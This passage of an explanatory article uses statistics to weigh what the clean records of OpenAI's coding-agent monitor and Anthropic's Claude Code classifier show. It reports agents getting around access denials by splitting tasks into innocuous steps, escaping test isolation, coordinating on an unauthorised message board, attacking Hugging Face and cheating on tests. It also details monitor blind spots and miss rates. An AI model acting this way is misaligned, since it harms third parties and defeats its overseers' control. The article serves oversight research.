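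Other lawsuits focus on what ChatGPT tells its users. In *Doe v. OpenAI*, filed in a California state court in April 2026, the plaintiff accuses the company of feeding a stalker's delusions (Watwe, *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*). The complaint includes a "failure to warn" claim, which in product cases usually means failing to warn people about a product's dangers, not failing to report a user to the police. Eight state attorneys general sued in October over claims that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others, according to The Indian Express. If these plaintiffs win, OpenAI may have to stop ChatGPT from playing along with violent fantasies, which could prevent some harm without reporting anyone.

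A legal duty to report could also lead AI companies to over-report, as banks do, if courts punish only the failure to report an attacker. A law could limit this by defining which cases companies must report and protecting them from liability when they reasonably decide that a case doesn't meet the definition. It could also require companies to publish how many of their referrals the police found to be groundless.

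## What does it mean when a monitor of AI agents finds nothing serious?

AI companies monitor their own models as well as their users. These models increasingly work as *agents*, which carry out long tasks by running commands, editing files and using other software. If a monitor has never found a serious case, the agents may be behaving well. But the monitor may also be missing serious cases, or they may be happening where it isn't running.

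### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

OpenAI's staff write software with agents that can access some of the company's systems, read the code behind its safeguards and sometimes try to change those safeguards. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes how the company watches them. A monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reads each conversation within 30 minutes of it ending, including the messages, the agent's commands and their results, and the *chain of thought* (the reasoning a model writes out while it works). It assigns any suspicious conversation a category and severity level and alerts staff.

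In five months, the monitor read tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and more serious problems such as "coherent scheming", where an agent deliberately works towards a goal it hides from people.

If "tens of millions" means 30 million sessions, there was one moderate alert for every 30,000 sessions, or about seven a day. That is few enough for people to investigate each one properly, so a serious case that the monitor wrongly rated as moderate would still have reached a person.

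The moderate alerts were still useful. In one case, an agent that was denied access to something tried several ways around the restriction, including splitting a suspicious task into small steps that each looked harmless. OpenAI found that its instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them, which made such incidents less common but did not end them. The company says it has found no evidence that its agents have motives beyond the task, such as self-preservation.

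### The rule of three

Suppose that serious misbehaviour occurs in a share r of all sessions, and that a perfect monitor reads n of them. If the sessions are independent of one another, the chance that it finds no cases is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−r × n)

This chance falls to 5% when r × n is about 3, because e⁻³ is 0.0498. If r were higher than 3 ÷ n, fewer than one run in 20 would have no cases. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for r is therefore about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

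With 30 million sessions, the upper bound on the rate of serious cases is 1 in 10 million. If the true number of sessions was 20 million, the bound is about 1 in 7 million, and if it was 90 million, 1 in 30 million. Even if a perfect monitor found nothing serious in 30 million sessions, there could still be about three serious cases in the next 30 million.

Medical researchers use the same rule when nobody in a drug trial has a serious side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for side effects. OpenAI has studied a very large number of sessions, so the main uncertainty is how thoroughly its monitor checks them.

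### How misses loosen the bound

If the monitor detects only a share d of serious cases, it gets a hit in r × d of the sessions, and the upper bound on r becomes

3 ÷ (n × d)

The table applies this to 30 million sessions with no hits. The last column shows the largest number of cases that the monitor would have at least a 5% chance of missing completely. For example, a monitor that detects half of all cases has a 6% chance of missing four out of four and a 3% chance of missing five out of five.

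| Detection rate | Upper bound on the rate of serious cases | Cases it could have missed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 10 million | 0 |
| 90% | 1 in 9 million | 1 |
| 50% | 1 in 5 million | 4 |
| 10% | 1 in 1 million | 28 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 298 |
| Unknown | none | no limit |

OpenAI's monitor belongs in the last row for now. According to Tarre, the company acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real work.

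Someone willing to guess a monitor's detection rate can still learn from a clean record. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that OpenAI's agents scheme in one session in a million, and a 90% chance that they never do. If the agents do scheme at that rate and the monitor detects 10% of cases, it should have found about three in 30 million sessions. Finding none therefore lowers the 10% estimate to about 0.6%. If the monitor detects only 1% of cases, finding none lowers the estimate only to 7.6%.

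The rule of three also assumes that sessions are independent, which is doubtful when the same model runs millions of them. A harmful tendency picked up in training could appear in thousands of sessions. If the 30 million sessions came from five models and none of the models schemed, counting models instead of sessions gives an upper bound of 45% on the share of models that scheme (1 minus the fifth root of 0.05). That is too pessimistic if new models closely resemble old ones, but the clean record is still much better evidence about the models OpenAI was using than about the next one.

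### Checking against employees' reports

One way to estimate how many cases a monitor misses is to collect cases that people found without it and count how many it also flagged. Tarre reports that OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and others that nobody had reported.

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* objects that this result means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour, because a leak that nobody noticed is missing from the comparison. The number of reports matters too. If employees reported ten cases and the monitor flagged all ten, it could still miss up to 26% of cases like them. If it flagged all of 100 reported cases, the upper bound would be about 3%.

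### Planting test cases

Testers can write dangerous cases themselves instead of relying on what employees happen to notice. OpenAI's latest monitor got a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage changes to code, but the company concedes that the test is easier for the monitor than real work in several ways.

The test should also cover every stage after the first flag. GovAI notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag planted attacks, but not how many of those attacks are kept by later filters and reach a human reviewer. Detection rates multiply across stages. If a monitor flags 95% of planted attacks, the filters keep 80% of those, and reviewers recognise 90% of the attacks they see, the whole system catches 68%.

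Anthropic has published more detail about a different safeguard, the classifier that approves actions in its programming agent, Claude Code. Claude Code originally asked users for permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and tended to stop reading them. In auto mode, a classifier instead decides whether to allow a command before it runs. A fast first check flags anything doubtful, and a slower second check reasons about the flagged actions.

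Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on two sets of dangerous ones:

| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real dangerous actions missed (of 52) | Invented data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, then in every 10,000 actions, using the first check alone would stop about one more dangerous action and block about 810 more harmless ones. A single false alarm does little damage because the agent usually finds another way to do the task, but 810 of them would slow it down considerably.

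The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. An employee refused each of these actions or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample, like employees' reports, omits actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

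Later tests gave other miss rates. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier missed 11% of 1,053 dangerous commands in a study with paid testers. Apollo Research, a safety company, wrote attacks to defeat the classifier, which missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it in response. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate in real use. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a much harsher test, which used tasks where it was deliberately unclear what the user had authorised. The classifier missed 115 of 142 actions that went too far, or 81%. This is a second-hand account, and the tasks were much more ambiguous than ordinary work, but it shows how much a miss rate can depend on who writes the test cases.

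Scheming would be even harder to imitate, because testers have no confirmed real example to copy. A monitor's score on planted scheming therefore depends partly on how well the testers guessed what real scheming would look like.

### Adding a second monitor

If two monitors check the same sessions and their misses are unrelated, the overlap between their hits reveals how many cases both missed:

estimated total cases = (first monitor's hits × second monitor's hits) ÷ cases both found

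Biologists use this method to count fish in a lake. Anthropic's study with paid testers provides a check on the method because the true total is known. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. They then ran the classifier on the same commands. Anthropic gives the totals and the two disagreements, and the other figures follow by subtraction.

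| | Tester refused | Tester approved | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| All | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The formula gives 937 × 143 ÷ 137, or about 978 dangerous commands. The true number was 1,053. The formula implies that there were 35 commands that neither the testers nor the classifier found, but there were 110. Some commands were evidently harder than others for both people and software to recognise.

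The same table shows what can go wrong when a company checks a monitor against employees' reports. Someone who knew only about the 143 commands that testers refused would see that the classifier had blocked 137 of them and conclude that it misses 4%, when it actually missed 11%. OpenAI's perfect match with its employees' reports could mislead in the same way, and by more if its employees report only the most obvious cases.

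Two monitors are more likely to make different mistakes if they read different things. Anthropic's classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions, so the agent's explanations cannot persuade it that something is safe. OpenAI's monitor also reads the chain of thought, where a bad intention may show even if the action looks normal. Anthropic describes the two approaches as complementary. But if neither monitor finds a serious case, the formula becomes zero times zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A second monitor can therefore help estimate how many moderate cases the first one misses, but not how many cases exist of a kind that neither has found.

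### Reading unflagged sessions

A company can also have people read a random sample of unflagged sessions. This doesn't depend on anyone guessing what misbehaviour looks like but, as with random tax audits, it rarely turns up very rare cases. Suppose one unflagged session in a million contains a serious case:

- To have a 50% chance of including at least one case, reviewers must read about 693,000 sessions.
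- To have a 95% chance, they must read about 3 million.
- If they overlook 30% of the cases they read, as radiologists did with rare cancers, they must read about 4.3 million.

At five minutes each, reading 3 million sessions would take 250,000 hours, or a year's work for about 140 people. A more realistic sample of 3,000 would take 250 hours. If reviewers found nothing serious in it, the upper bound on the rate of serious cases would be 1 in 1,000, so there could still be as many as 30,000 among 30 million sessions. Such a sample is more useful for estimating how often agents bend minor rules.

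Reviewers can do better by concentrating on sessions where serious harm is most likely, such as those in which an agent has access to passwords or security systems. If 1% of sessions contained 90% of the serious cases, reviewers would have to read only about 33,000 of those sessions for a 95% chance of finding a serious case, which would take about 2,800 hours. However, they would need to know in advance which 1% to read.

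### The agents that nobody was monitoring

All of these methods estimate what a monitor misses in the sessions it reads. The burglary example in *Missing data as data* shows why the sessions it doesn't read matter too. If 99% of a city's residents answer a survey and none reports a burglary, burglaries there are probably rare. If only 10% answer, there could still be many.

OpenAI's monitor seemed close to the first case, because it covered all but less than 0.1% of traffic in March 2026, and the exceptions were mainly in unusual or local setups. Out of 30 million sessions, that would still leave up to 30,000 unmonitored, and unusual setups may carry risks that are uncommon elsewhere. The larger gap was work that the coding monitor was never meant to cover.

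In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet, but some got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of those had joined the attack. The agents were mainly looking for a way to cheat on their tests, so agents can do serious harm without the kind of scheming that OpenAI's highest severity level describes.

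OpenAI ran monitors that read agents' chains of thought on many training runs and most internal coding work. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The company had also switched off other safeguards for these tests to measure everything the models could do.

The tests involved tens of thousands of agents. Adding 30,000 unmonitored agents to 30 million coding sessions would raise the share of sessions without monitoring by only 0.1 percentage points, but that small share included every agent that took part in the attack. The useful measure of coverage is the share of serious cases that happen where a monitor is running, which can be very different from the share of sessions monitored.

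Ordinary security tools did pick up some of the activity. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists an alert on 27 June, about two weeks before the attack. Staff traced it to the same kind of test and found agents using a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Another team had noticed similar behaviour in late May. Better coverage would therefore have helped only if someone had also acted on the alerts.

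OpenAI claims that the monitoring system it was running in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. By then, the company had used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitor's detection of this kind of behaviour. The claim is plausible, but a monitor that detects an attack its developers have already studied may not detect a different one. Wijk and colleagues did not check the claim because OpenAI's report was outside the scope of their investigation.

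The timing of a check also matters. In March, OpenAI's coding monitor read conversations only after they had ended, which works when sessions are short. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran for a day or more, so a monitor that waited for them to finish could have flagged the attack too late. Claude Code's classifier avoids this delay by checking actions before they run, but it doesn't check file reads or edits to files in the user's project, because Anthropic considers these actions low-risk or easy to reverse.

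OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and tests in which its most capable models use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and if they can't, the company expects them to pause the work. This rule will pause some harmless experiments, but staff can no longer let a serious alert pass just because nobody is sure what it means.

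The AI Security Institute, a British government body, had a similar gap. It acknowledged that it was not continuously monitoring the agents in its own cybersecurity tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*. It is now introducing constant monitoring.

GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of model outputs they monitor for each type of deployment. Separate figures for coding, training and testing would have shown outsiders that OpenAI's clean record in March did not cover the tests that went wrong in July.
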